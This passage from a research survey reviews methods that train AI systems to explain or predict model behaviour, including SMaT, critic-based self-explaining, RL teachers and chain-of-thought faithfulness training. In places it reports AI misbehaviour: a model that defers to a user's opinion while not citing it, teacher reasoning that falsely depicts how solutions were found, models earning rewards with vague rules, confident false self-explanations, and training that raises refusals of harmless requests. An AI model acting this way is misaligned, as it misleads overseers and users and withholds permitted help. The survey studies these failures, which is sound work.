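3. *Outer step.* The program measures the temporary student's error on other inputs, changes $\phi$ to reduce that error, and discards the temporary student.

The outer step needs a gradient through a gradient, because the formula for the temporary student already contains one:

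$$\theta' = \theta_{t+1} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[L_{\text{sim}} + \beta L_{\text{expl}}\big]$$

Only $L_{\text{expl}}$ depends on $\phi$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{sim}}(\theta') = -\eta\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{expl}}}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{sim}}(\theta')$$

The explanation pulls the student's parameters in some direction, and the outer step shifts that direction towards one that would reduce the student's error on new inputs. The matrix of second derivatives is enormous for a student with millions of parameters, but the program only needs its product with one vector, which it can compute without storing the matrix.

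A toy case shows the order of events. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews using only the word "sequel". The student has one parameter $a$, the share of its attention on that word, and its error on new reviews is $(1-a)^2$. The explainer also has one parameter, the share $\phi$ of its map on "sequel". Let the penalty be $(a-\phi)^2$ with $\beta = 1$, and ignore the student's other training loss. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step moves $a$ halfway to $\phi$.

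| Part of the update | Student's $a$ | Explainer's $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Inner step | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Look-ahead step (temporary) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Outer step, with a learning rate of 0.4 | back to 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Next inner step | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The outer gradient is $-2(1-0.45)\times 0.5 = -0.55$, so $\phi$ rises by 0.22. Without this change, the next inner step would take the student only to 0.45. The explainer has begun to highlight the shortcut, because a student that ignores it cannot predict this teacher.

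Looking only one step ahead favours explanations that help the student immediately, which may not be the ones that would help most over a full course of training.

The look-ahead step resembles the "pilot update" in *BERT Learns to Teach* (Zhou, Xu and McAuley, 2021). Zhou and colleagues wanted to compress a large teacher network into a small student network. They train a copy of the student on a batch of examples, test it on a separate "quiz set", update the teacher to improve the result, and then train the real student on the same batch. They change the teacher because they want a good student, whereas SMaT changes only the explainer. Fernandes and colleagues report that the extra step made training more stable.

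### Selecting attention heads with sparsemax

The explainer is a weighted combination of the teacher's attention heads. For each head $h$, it averages the match scores between queries and keys over all positions, which gives one score per word or image patch, $s^h$. It then combines the heads and applies a softmax:

$$E(x) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_h s^h\Big)$$

The explainer learns only the weights $\lambda_h$, which are never negative, sum to one, and stay the same for every input. The film-review teacher has 48 heads, so its explainer has 48 adjustable numbers.

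The explainer combines the heads' scores before the softmax, so the result differs from an ordinary average of attention maps. Suppose two heads separately give three words the weights (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.09, 0.90). Averaging these weights gives (0.46, 0.09, 0.46), but averaging the scores before the softmax gives (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). The second word, which has a moderate weight in both heads, ends up almost level with the other two, which each have a high weight in only one head.

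To obtain the weights, Fernandes and colleagues apply *sparsemax* to the parameters $\phi$. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed this function as an alternative to softmax that can return exact zeros. It finds the set of weights closest to the original scores:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_p \lVert p - z\rVert^2 \quad\text{with } p_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \textstyle\sum_i p_i = 1$$

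The solution subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero. Take three heads with scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. For all three weights to be positive and sum to 1, $\tau$ would have to be $(1.7-1)/3 \approx 0.23$, but the third score is lower than that. With two heads, $\tau$ is $(1.6-1)/2 = 0.3$, and the weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0). Softmax gives about (0.48, 0.32, 0.20), so the weakest head still gets a fifth of the weight.

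With 48 or 144 heads, small contributions from many unhelpful heads can outweigh the few that matter. SMaT left only a small subset of heads active in each experiment, and their position depended on the task. The pattern for images was the opposite of that for translations, so no simple rule such as "use the last layer" would have worked for both.

Sparsemax also affects how the explainer learns. Martins and Astudillo show that its derivative is $\delta_{ij} - 1/|S|$ when heads $i$ and $j$ are both in the active set $S$ ($\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise), and zero if either head is inactive. A head with zero weight therefore gets no gradient. The gradients on the active heads sum to zero, so a plain gradient step can raise the threshold but never lower it. Once such a step has eliminated a head, later ones cannot bring it back. SMaT starts with equal weights, so every head can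 receive a gradient at first.

### Results on reviews, images and translations

Fernandes and colleagues tested SMaT on three tasks. The film-review teacher was a small version of ELECTRA, a language model similar to BERT. The image teacher was a vision transformer that sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. The third teacher, XLM-R, predicted how people would score machine translations for six language pairs. Students learned from a fraction of the data available to their teachers.

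The table gives medians over five students. The figures for reviews and images are percentages of the student's outputs that match the teacher's, and those for translations are correlations between the student's scores and the teacher's. "Gradient size" is the length of the gradient vector for each word or patch.

| Explanation | Reviews, 500 examples | Reviews, 2,000 | Images, 2,250 | Images, 9,000 | Translations, 2,100 | Translations, 8,400 |
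|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 0.746 | 0.789 |
| Gradient size | 81.7 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 85.1 | 0.807 | 0.864 |
| Gradient times input | 84.8 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 0.685 | 0.714 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 0.669 | 0.704 |
| Attention, last layer | 80.9 | 91.5 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Attention, all layers | 83.0 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 0.812 | 0.847 |
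| SMaT | 91.5 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 0.816 | 0.856 |

The largest gain was on film reviews. With 500 examples, SMaT raised the student's agreement with the teacher by almost 10 points, to the level that last-layer attention reached with 2,000. It beat the best fixed method by more than 6 points with 500 examples and by 1.4 points with 2,000.

On images, learned explanations improved the student by 1.9 points over no explanations with 2,250 examples, and by 0.8 points with 9,000. A plain average of the attention heads provided most of that gain. Learning the heads' weights added 0.6 points with 2,250 examples and almost nothing with 9,000.

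On translations, simple gradient sizes did about as well as SMaT, slightly worse with 2,100 examples and slightly better with 8,400. With 4,200, SMaT scored 0.863 and gradient size 0.854, but SMaT was more consistent. The middle half of its students scored between 0.84 and 0.87, compared with 0.71 to 0.85 for gradient size. Fernandes and colleagues attribute SMaT's small decline with more data to chance differences in which languages the samples contained.

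The tasks also differ in what agreement with the teacher measures. The film-review teacher is right 91 per cent of the time, so most of the rise from 81.7 to 91.5 per cent could come from students getting better at judging reviews. The test by Pruthi and colleagues has the same problem. The highest score, 92.8 per cent, shows only that students copied some of the teacher's mistakes.

The translation teacher is far less accurate. Its scores have a correlation of 0.63 with the human scores, so a student that reproduced the human scores perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.63 with the teacher. Every student in the table scored higher, which means they had learned patterns specific to the teacher. Translation is therefore the better test of whether explanations convey how the teacher behaves, and on this task learning the explainer brought no clear advantage over using gradient sizes.

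The film-review students also had more room to improve than the BERT student of Pruthi and colleagues. After 1,000 examples without explanations, they agreed with their teacher on 83.4 per cent of reviews, compared with 91.5 per cent for the BERT student. ELECTRA's small size may explain part of the difference. The students without explanations may also have been undertrained, because Fernandes and colleagues trained the students with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler procedure than the one they used for the teachers.

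### An advantage for attention

To use an explanation, a student must have something to compare it with. In these experiments, the student always compared the teacher's explanation with its own attention map, built in the same way as SMaT's explainer. When the teacher's explanation also came from attention, it was the kind of pattern the student could easily produce, but gradient maps had to fit the form of an attention map.

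The penalty weight $\beta$ was 5 for attention explanations and 0.2 for gradient ones. Fernandes and colleagues chose the lower value because it worked better, so it did not put the gradients at a disadvantage. But the gradient scores also went through a softmax, which shrinks the relative differences between small numbers. If three words had gradients of 0.03, 0.01 and 0, the softmax would give them 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329, nearly erasing the threefold difference between the first two. Pruthi and colleagues had kept only the highest-scoring words, and integrated gradients then helped their BERT students. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that skipping this selection may explain why the fixed methods did worse in their tests.

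A further experiment on translations, with 4,200 training examples, shows how much depends on the student's side. It compared sparsemax with other ways of turning the parameters into head weights, including *1.5-entmax*, a compromise between sparsemax and softmax. Students without explanations scored 0.772.

| Function for the head weights | Attention averaged over all heads | SMaT |
|---|---|---|
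| Sparsemax | 0.819 | 0.863 |
| No normalisation | 0.778 | 0.800 |
| Softmax | 0.735 | 0.744 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.715 | 0.716 |

With softmax, students did worse than with no explanations at all. Much of the benefit of sparsemax seems to come from how the student combines its own heads, rather than from helping SMaT find the teacher's best heads. The explanations in the middle column are a plain average of the teacher's heads, with no weights to learn, so the choice of function can affect how the student combines its heads but not the explanations themselves. Replacing softmax with sparsemax still raised the score by 0.085 there, compared with 0.119 for SMaT.

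Softmax may have done poorly because its weights changed too slowly. When all 144 heads have equal weight, a small change in one parameter moves the softmax weights 144 times less than the sparsemax weights, so with the same learning rate a softmax student would hardly move away from the average of its heads. The penalty would then constrain all the heads at once, whereas Stacey and colleagues had found it better to train three selected heads than a whole layer. If this explanation is right, a higher learning rate might have improved the softmax results.

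The teacher and students also appear to have started from the same pretrained model in each task. A student's attention heads may therefore already work much like the corresponding heads in the teacher, which would make the teacher's attention maps unusually easy to copy. Testing students of a different design would show how much of the gain depends on this.

### Human-like explanations without human labels

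Fernandes and colleagues also compared the explanations with words that people had marked. People marked the words that support a positive or negative label in film reviews, and the wrong words in translations. Agreement is measured by AUC, in this case the chance that an explanation scores a marked word above an unmarked one. Only the methods in the last two rows of the table used the human marks to pick the best layer or head.

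| Explanation | Film reviews | Translations, original text | Translations, translated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Gradient size | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SMaT | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Best layer, chosen with human marks | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
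| Best head, chosen with human marks | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

On film reviews, SMaT matched people nearly as well as the best head did, without using any human annotations. This is useful in practice because finding the best head requires annotations. The result is weaker on translations, where SMaT matched people about as well as gradient sizes did and stayed 0.06 below the best head in the translated text.

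For images, three volunteers ranked four unlabelled explanations by how closely they matched how the volunteers would explain a similar decision. Fernandes and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating game players. SMaT came first with 4.3, ahead of averaged attention at 0.7, integrated gradients at −2.1 and gradient times input at −2.7. The volunteers were graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew. The explanations appeared in random order, which limits the chance of favouritism, but three people are too few to say much about people in general. The comparison did not include gradient size, the strongest rival on translations.

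Fernandes and colleagues conclude that teaching success is a good proxy for plausibility. Their results on these tasks support this, though the sample is small. Across the six explainers that used no human marks, the rank correlation between teaching success and agreement with people is 0.94 for film reviews with 1,000 examples and 0.72 for the original text of translations with 4,200 examples.

This may hold only for teachers that rely on much the same evidence as people. None of the three experiments used a teacher with a known shortcut, like the X-ray network that had partly learned to recognise where an image came from. They therefore could not show whether SMaT would reveal the shortcut or learn explanations that only look sensible.

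The volunteers judged which explanation looked right. They did not try to predict the image model's outputs, so the study provides no evidence that SMaT helps human students.

### Test data, new students and faithfulness

Fernandes and colleagues use the same symbol for the inputs of the outer step and for the held-out test set on which they measure the final score, which leaves open whether SMaT trained its explainer on the test set. For film reviews, they describe separate training, development and test sets for the student but don't state which one the outer step used. Their software takes a validation set for training the explainer, so the test data may well have been kept out of that training. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their quiz set separate from the validation data.

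Even in the worst case, the damage would probably be limited, because the student never trains on the inputs of the outer step, and information about them can reach the student only through 48 or 144 head weights. An explainer with millions of parameters would be a greater concern.

The students in the tables also learned alongside the explainer. Milli and colleagues had found that networks trained together can develop codes that only they can use. SMaT leaves less room for this because it applies the same head weights to every input, and because the student gets no explanations on new inputs, so a hidden signal for the label would not help the student there. But Fernandes and colleagues do not report what happens when a new student learns from the finished explainer. This would be the natural test of whether the explanations are good in themselves or only suited one student at one stage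 of its training.

They did not measure faithfulness either, although a deletion test on the teacher would have been a direct check.

The attribution method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues makes a useful contrast, because it also learns one coefficient per attention head. The score of a word or sentence $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h a_i^h$$

where $a_i^h$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to it, and the coefficients $\theta_h$ may be negative. Because the method fits them to the results of removal tests, its training target is faithfulness itself. Removing the parts of a text with low scores even improved a model's answers to questions about the rest. SMaT could use the same target in place of a student's success, or combine the two. Comparing the heads that each target selects would show whether the explanations that teach best are also the most faithful.

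SMaT does not change how reliable the teacher is. It can help someone find a fault in a model, but fixing it requires another method.

### Using a critic to change the model

*Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) goes further by changing the model that gives the explanations. This model, the *learner*, first trains on the task and explains its outputs. A second model, the *critic*, then tries to do the same task from the explanations. The learner's training loss includes how well the critic does, alongside the ordinary task loss.

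In one version, both models are convolutional networks, the explanations are attribution maps, and the critic has to classify an image from its map alone. Stammer and colleagues tested this version on two sets of handwritten digits, each with a shortcut that fails in the test images. The shortcut is the shade of a grey square in DecoyMNIST, as in the digit test of Ross and colleagues, and the colour of the digit in ColorMNIST. The table gives accuracy in per cent over five runs. In half of the tests, the critic's images did not contain the shortcut, and ordinary training also used those images.

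| Dataset | Critic's images | Ordinary training | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | With shortcut | 63.5 | 79.0 |
| DecoyMNIST | Without shortcut | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| ColorMNIST | With shortcut | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| ColorMNIST | Without shortcut | 87.2 | 46.0 |

On DecoyMNIST, the critic made the learner more reliable even though neither had seen an image without the shortcut. A likely reason is that an attribution map shows where the important pixels are but not necessarily how bright they are. A map that marks the grey square therefore gives the critic little information about the digit, while one that marks the digit's strokes shows its shape.

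On ColorMNIST, the map marks the digit's pixels whether the learner uses their shape or their colour. The critic can recognise the digit from its outline either way, so its success is no evidence that the learner uses the shape. Accuracy fell by 41 points in one case. Stammer and colleagues describe such maps as insufficient explanations because they cannot distinguish the right feature from the wrong one. Gradient penalties have the same problem when a shortcut lies inside the marked region.

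Because the critic sees the explanation when it has to name the class, the learner can encode the class in the explanation, a problem SMaT avoids. On ordinary handwritten digits, a linear model identified the digit from 12 per cent of the explanations before training with the critic and from 99.9 per cent afterwards. Stammer and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations concentrate on what matters for the task, but label leakage would also produce this result. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency improved on all four datasets they tested, which supports their reading because it suggests that the learner came to depend more on the pixels it marked.

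A control experiment used a critic that guesses at random. With 3,000 ordinary digits, accuracy was 93.8 per cent without a critic, 94.3 with a real one and 93.1 with a random one, so the content of the feedback made a small difference. The DecoyMNIST result, which matters most for reliability, had no such control.

### Language models as students

Recent research on simulability has largely moved from trained students to language models that read the explanations. In principle, an explainer could learn from such a model's success, as SMaT learns from a student's. In 2026, however, Hong and Roth found that explanations built from attributions helped a judge model but not a trained student, so training an explainer to help the judge might not produce explanations that teach a student.

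*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises a more basic problem: a language model in the student's place can answer without using the explanation. An explainer trained with a reader that already knows the answers would get little useful feedback, because its explanations would hardly affect the score. The paper also cites Yao and colleagues (2023), who argue that simulability alone is not enough to evaluate explanations written by people.

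## Teaching with written explanations

A written explanation can contain facts, arguments and worked steps, so it can teach much more than a map can. But teaching a student to predict the teacher can conflict with teaching it to do the task. Suppose the teacher is a language model that adds column by column without carrying, so it answers 32 to 27 + 15. A student told about this error can predict that the teacher will answer 42 to 38 + 14, but doesn't learn to add correctly. A student given a textbook explanation of carrying learns to add, but wrongly predicts that the teacher will answer 52.

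Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) point out in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* that researchers usually treat a student's success at predicting the teacher as evidence that an explanation is faithful. The student's success at the task itself shows only that the explanation was useful.

### Choosing when to explain

Saha and colleagues studied how a teacher language model can help a weaker student model do a task. The student normally writes its own reasoning before it answers. When the teacher intervenes, its explanation replaces that reasoning. A budget limits the share of questions the teacher may explain.

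The main test used yes/no questions that take several facts to answer. The student, Flan-T5-Large, answered 58 per cent correctly with its own reasoning and 63 per cent when a larger model from the same family explained every question. Explanations by people helped more. When the smaller model taught the larger one, the larger model did worse the more often the smaller one explained.

To spend the budget well, the teacher estimates how likely the student is to give the correct answer without an explanation ($\hat c_{\text{pre}}$) and with one ($\hat c_{\text{post}}$). It learns to do this from a few examples of the student's earlier answers. The expected benefit is the difference:

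$$\hat U = \hat c_{\text{post}} - \hat c_{\text{pre}}$$

| Question (invented) | Without explanation | With explanation | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

If the teacher can explain only one question, it should choose A. It should not explain C even if it has budget to spare, because that explanation would probably mislead the student.

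With this rule, explaining 20 per cent of the questions raised accuracy by up to 7 points. Accuracy peaked at 71 per cent when the teacher explained 40 per cent of the questions, and fell back to 63 per cent when it explained all of them. With a teacher that knew the student's real confidence, accuracy reached 81 per cent, so better estimates of confidence would help.

However, the rule requires the correct answers, and some of the gain comes from the teacher using them to withhold explanations that would mislead the student. When the teacher used its own answers instead, the gain at a 20 per cent budget was only about 2 points. It was up to 5 points when LLaMA-65B, a much stronger teacher, taught LLaMA-7B.

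Saha and colleagues also tried to fit the explanations to the student. They gave the teacher examples of human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones, instead of random human explanations. This added about 2 points, but with the LLaMA models the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

In another experiment, the teacher explained ten example questions and the student then answered new ones alone. The student, LLaMA-7B, improved from 55 to 61.6 per cent accuracy as it saw more examples. Examples with answers but no explanations raised its accuracy to 59 per cent, which means much of the improvement did not depend on the explanations.

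A teacher can also make a student less accurate. When Saha and colleagues reversed the ranking, so that the teacher explained the questions with the lowest expected benefit first, the student's accuracy fell to chance once the teacher had explained 60 per cent of the questions. This experiment changed only which questions the teacher explained. In a separate experiment, they gave the teacher false explanations to imitate, which lowered the student's accuracy by 2 points.

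### Rewarding the student's success

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) of the Japanese company Sakana AI trained the teacher itself to write better explanations. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a large model to solve hard problems, then train smaller student models to imitate its written reasoning. But the large model gets a reward only when it finds the right answer, so it learns little from problems it never solves. Cetin and colleagues instead gave their teacher both the problem and the correct solution, so it only had to write the reasoning that connects them.

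The reward comes from a student model that reads this reasoning. Let $q$ be the problem, $s$ the solution and $t$ the teacher's reasoning, and let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each token:

$$r = r_{\text{solution}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{gap}}$$

$$r_{\text{solution}} = \text{mean}_j \ln p_S(s_j \mid q, t) + \alpha \min_j \ln p_S(s_j \mid q, t)$$

$$r_{\text{gap}} = \text{mean}_k\, KL_k + \alpha \max_k KL_k, \qquad KL_k = KL\big(p_T(t_k \mid q, s),\, p_S(t_k \mid q)\big)$$

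Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. The solution term is high if the student assigns the correct solution a high probability given the reasoning. The gap term measures how unlikely each step would be for a student given only the problem and the previous steps. Because of the minimum and maximum, one badly explained token still counts in a long text. Cetin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3 and $\alpha$ to 0.01.

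The gap term is there to stop the teacher from giving the solution away. Suppose the teacher starts its reasoning with the final number. Because it has the solution, it gives that number a probability of 0.9, but the student gives it only 0.01. If we lump all other tokens together, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.8$$

For an ordinary step with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is only 0.08. Without the gap term, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its reasoning, a form of label leakage. Students trained on these texts averaged 34.1 per cent on three tests, down from 39.2 per cent before training. Without the minimum and maximum, the teacher padded its text with repetitive steps, which diluted the difficult ones, and students averaged 47.4 per cent.

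The teacher had 7 billion parameters. The table compares students that learned from its reasoning with students that learned from the edited reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The scores are average accuracy in per cent on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), other mathematics problems (MATH 500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Source of the reasoning | 7B student, 1,000 problems | 7B student, 17,000 | 32B student, 1,000 | 32B student, 17,000 |
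|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 39.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, edited | 42.4 | 46.6 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Trained 7B teacher | 47.4 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

The small teacher did better in every comparison, even with a student more than four times its size, but its lead was small with 17,000 problems. On AIME, which has only 30 problems and counts for a third of the average, it led by one problem with both students.

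The small teacher also depended on the large one, because both it and the student that supplied the reward had first learned the format from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Even before reinforcement learning, students improved 90 per cent as much from the best of the small teacher's 16 explanations for each problem as they did from DeepSeek-R1's.

The skill carried over to a new task, a puzzle in which the student combines given numbers to reach a target. Without further training, the teacher wrote explanations for 16,000 puzzles. Students that learned from these explanations did better than a model trained directly on the puzzles with reinforcement learning.

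These texts are, by design, false accounts of how the teacher reached the solution. The teacher already had the solution, but its reasoning reads as if it were working on the problem for the first time, with guesses and checks. It was even instructed to show the backtracking that led to the solution. The gap term adds to this by penalising anything that only someone who knew the solution would write. This doesn't matter to a student learning mathematics, but it would mislead someone reading the text to find out how the teacher works.

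### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the model

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used the other aim, predicting the model, as the training signal. Like Scaffold-Maximizing Training, their method rewards explanations that help someone predict a model's outputs on new inputs. But the model writes these explanations itself, as reasoning before its answer, so training changes the model too.

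They took questions with two possible answers and added a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of them. The model reasons and answers with the cue present. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. Reasoning counts as faithful if this prediction is right. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning up to ten times until the simulator succeeds. The loss then makes faithful reasoning $r^+$ more likely and unfaithful reasoning $r^-$ less likely:

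$$L = -R\ln p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R\ln\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question with its cue, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that follow the reasoning. The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing only the answer.

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first detected 12 per cent of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87 per cent and raised false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of the other cases.

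In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user adds that they think it wasn't. The trained model first argues that it was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its response to match the user's view, and answers no. The original model gives the same answer without giving the user's opinion as a reason. Training made the reasoning more faithful but did not make the model more reliable, because it still deferred to the user.

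The method worked much less well on ordinary follow-up questions, such as one that replaces "most" with "least", where simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the rise came from answers that had become easier to predict even without the reasoning. Training on cues also did not carry over to these questions.

Cues against an answer were also difficult. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model's combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34 to 72 per cent with cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 per cent with cues against one. A model can therefore learn to report one kind of influence without learning to report influence in general.

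### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model's general descriptions of its behaviour instead of its reasoning about a single answer. The model describes how it handles a type of request, and separately responds to one such request. A score measures whether the description fits the response. Training can improve the score by changing the description, the behaviour or both.

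The first test used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The model learned to produce flips for all the coins but was told the probabilities for only half of them. For 40 of the others, the model was rewarded according to how likely its own flips would be if the probability it stated were true. For example, if seven of ten flips are heads, a stated probability of 0.7 gives a log likelihood of −6.1, which is higher than the −6.9 for 0.5.

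Pres and colleagues measured the fit between stated and actual probabilities with $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always stating the average. On ten coins left out of this training, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model given the true probabilities of the 40 training coins scored 0.62, so comparing descriptions with behaviour worked about as well as supplying the correct descriptions.

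The second test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 756 safety-related requests. The model wrote a short rule about what it would refuse, and a jury of language models judged whether its responses followed the rule. Another model, Gemini, then used each rule to write one request that Llama should refuse and one that it should answer. After Pres and colleagues trained the model only on the rules it wrote, it refused 92 per cent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 36 per cent, and still answered 99 per cent of those it was supposed to answer.

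The trained rules also improved Gemini's predictions on 400 borderline requests written without them. This test matters because a clearer rule may simply make it easier to write clear-cut requests. The original rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse than having no rule, whereas the trained rules closed 81 per cent of the gap to perfect accuracy.

Training only the behaviour made the model safer but, unlike changing the description, did not make it easier to predict. The share of harmful requests that succeeded in a standard test fell from 15 to 0.5 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 per cent. After this training, predictions of the model's responses to the borderline requests were worse with the rules than without any.

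The model can also earn the reward with vague rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any response, and it often drifted towards them. Pres and colleagues countered this with a fixed format for the rules and with jurors who held conflicting ethical views, since a vague rule would divide them. The training data must also include requests that the model refuses. Qwen3-8B refused so few that its rules about refusals were barely tested.

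### Explanations that help only weak readers

Planted cues and refusals are narrow cases. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations. An AI agent picked out an odd response, edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, a model misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

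These experiments can expose plausible but false reasons. When a model was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, it included *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and wrote that it was a big hit. When the show was moved from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Its place in the list mattered far more than its fame, although a reader who believed the model's explanation would have expected no change.

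Karvonen and colleagues then trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of such investigations to explain their own behaviour. Five other models predicted whether particular edits would change that behaviour, with and without the explanations. The Qwen models' explanations did not help before this training. Afterwards, they helped the weakest of the five models but misled the strongest, because they often contained specific, confident claims that were wrong.

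A higher teaching score therefore doesn't show that a text is true. A weak reader may benefit from an explanation that points to roughly the right part of the prompt, even if its details are false. A strong reader can already find that part, so the false details can do more harm. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. If so, the choice of person or model matters a great deal.

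It worked better to train the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations and is much stronger than the smaller of the two models. But their accuracy did not seem to come from access to their own inner workings. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned from 23,944 examples of their own behaviour and the same number of the other's, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. So even when a model describes itself correctly, an outside observer may have been able to write the same description from the same evidence.

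### People as learners

Experiments with people have mostly tested whether explanations teach a task. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) used images rather than text. Online workers learned to identify butterflies, eye diseases or handwritten Chinese characters from 20 images, chosen either at random or by an algorithm designed to teach well. After each guess, everyone saw the correct label, and some also saw a map from an image classifier that highlighted the parts typical of that label. The workers then took a test on 20 more images without feedback. About 40 people took part in each condition. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

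| Task | Random images, labels only | Random images, with maps | Chosen images, labels only | Chosen images, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Eye scans | 51.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| Chinese characters | 47.1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 46.4 |

The random images give the fairest comparison, because the algorithm chose different images when it took the maps into account. Maps raised accuracy by about 12 points on the eye scans and the characters. The 2-point gain on butterflies could easily be due to chance, because with 40 people and 20 questions each, the standard error of the difference is at least 2.4 points.

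The images the algorithm chose failed for Chinese characters. The fourth image was an unusual example of its character, and most people got it wrong and then did worse on that character in the test. The algorithm had relied on a neural network's measure of similarity. When Mac Aodha and colleagues instead used people's judgements of which characters looked alike, and rated by hand how clear the maps were, accuracy rose to 65.4 per cent.

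The study had no group that saw maps from the wrong images. A flashing highlight may make people look more carefully wherever it appears, and random marks had helped one of the student models that Pruthi and colleagues tested. The maps also showed evidence for the correct label whether or not the classifier would have chosen it, so people learned about butterflies and eyes rather than about the classifier.

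The two aims coincide when the teacher is better at the task than its students, because predicting its answers is then a good way to do the task. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts that were new to human chess but teachable, and taught them to four grandmasters. They compared the grandmasters' choices before and after showing them AlphaZero's moves, and concluded that even the best human players can learn such knowledge.

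With only four people, this comparison can't easily separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practice. The grandmasters also learned from moves rather than from a written account of the concepts, so they may have come to choose AlphaZero's moves for their own reasons.
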